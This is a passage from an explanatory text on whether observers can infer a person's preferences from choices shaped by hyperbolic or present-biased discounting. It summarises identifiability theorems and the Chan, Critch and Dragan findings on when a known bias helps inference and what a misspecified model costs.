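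Skalse and Abate show that in nearly any task of limited length, for every set of rewards there is another that produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic agent but a different best plan for an exponential one. The only exception is when the two discount functions give the same weight to a delay of one step, which for k = 1 means γ = 0.5. Even then, the ambiguity appears in some tasks if the weights differ at longer delays.

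Evans and colleagues can draw firmer conclusions because they assume more, namely that utility in their example comes from the restaurants and lies within a limited range. A pleasant step that exactly cancels a person's reluctance to approach a donut is possible but rather contrived. The theorem shows only that the observed choices do not exclude such alternatives, not that they are plausible. To exclude them, the observer needs something else, such as general knowledge about walking and food.

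A similar result holds for β–δ discounting. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for any β and δ, an observer can find utilities that exactly reproduce a sophisticated agent's choices. The choices alone are therefore no evidence of present bias.

An observer can narrow down β and δ by comparing situations where an action has the same immediate utility but different consequences. On a street like Alice's, the observer might watch someone choose between the same donut and cafes at different distances. With two suitable comparisons, only a limited number of combinations of β and δ usually fit the choices. The estimates may still be imprecise, because different combinations can put the same weight on the next period. That weight is 0.594 for an agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 and for one with β =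 0.66 and δ = 0.9, so the two differ only in how they weigh later periods. Abbring and colleagues find that ordinary choice data determine the product of β and δ well, but each factor poorly.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) shows that an observer can recover the exact values of β, δ and the utilities when a sophisticated agent's choices vary over time in a task with a fixed end. This is consistent with the theorem of Abbring and colleagues, which allows utilities to differ freely from one date to the next. Recovering a unique answer requires some restriction on the utilities.

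Abbring and colleagues recommend looking directly for preference reversals, or for people willing to restrict their own future choices. Alice's turn into the side street is evidence of a preference reversal, provided the observer can rule out both a false belief and a change of taste.

### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some biased behaviour reveals more about a person's tastes than rational behaviour does, if the observer knows the bias.

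On the original map, for example, an exponential walker with γ = 0.9 goes to D1 if the cafe is worth less than about 11.3 to her and to the cafe otherwise, so an observer can infer from her route only whether its value is above or below that threshold. A naive hyperbolic walker with k = 1 has three possible destinations, separated by thresholds at 13.2 and 18. If she stops at D2, an observer who understands why can infer that the cafe's value to her is between 13.2 and 18, even though stopping there is a poor outcome for her.

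In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way no matter how much they cared about speed, but a short-sighted driver with a strong preference for speed went off the road to overtake. Watching the most short-sighted driver gave the observer about half the information needed to identify which of four possible sets of preferences the driver had, while watching the most far-sighted driver gave almost none.

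The researchers also tested eight kinds of bias in small, randomly generated decision problems. With enough data, seven of the eight were, at some strength, more informative than rational behaviour. The comparison used the best strength for each bias, so it shows that a bias can help an observer, not that human biases usually do.

One of the eight was a different form of hyperbolic discounting from Alice's. Under its formula, a single reward U at a distance of d steps is worth U/(1 + kdU). Two such rewards keep the same ranking as both come closer, so an agent of this kind would never take Alice's detour. The result for that agent therefore provides little evidence about time inconsistency.

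### What a wrong model costs

In the same simulations, Chan and colleagues tested observers who treated a biased agent as rational but noisy. These observers often did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior beliefs. An observer who sees Alice at D2 several times may make the same mistake, growing more confident each time that she prefers donuts.

A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness was better than treating short-sightedness as noise. Alice's case looks similar in the table of limits above. If her k is 3 but the observer assumes 1, the observer may underestimate how much she likes the lunch but still correctly concludes that she prefers it to a donut.

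An observer's mistakes about an agent's foresight can matter more. In the kale and donut simulation, the impulsive system could be naive or sophisticated about what the deliberate system would do. An observer who applied the naive model to the sophisticated agent inferred the wrong tastes, but one who applied the sophisticated model to the naive agent still ranked the tastes correctly.

An observer could try to learn the bias from data instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), using a planner that a neural network could learn. The benefit was small compared with the errors the approximate planner introduced. They accept that building people's biases into the model would be better if the observer knew them in advance.

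Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because nobody has a direct record of a real person's rewards. Asking people for their true preferences would require assumptions about how biases affect their answers. Evans and colleagues instead used other people's judgements as their standard, and they say finding an alternative is a priority for later work.
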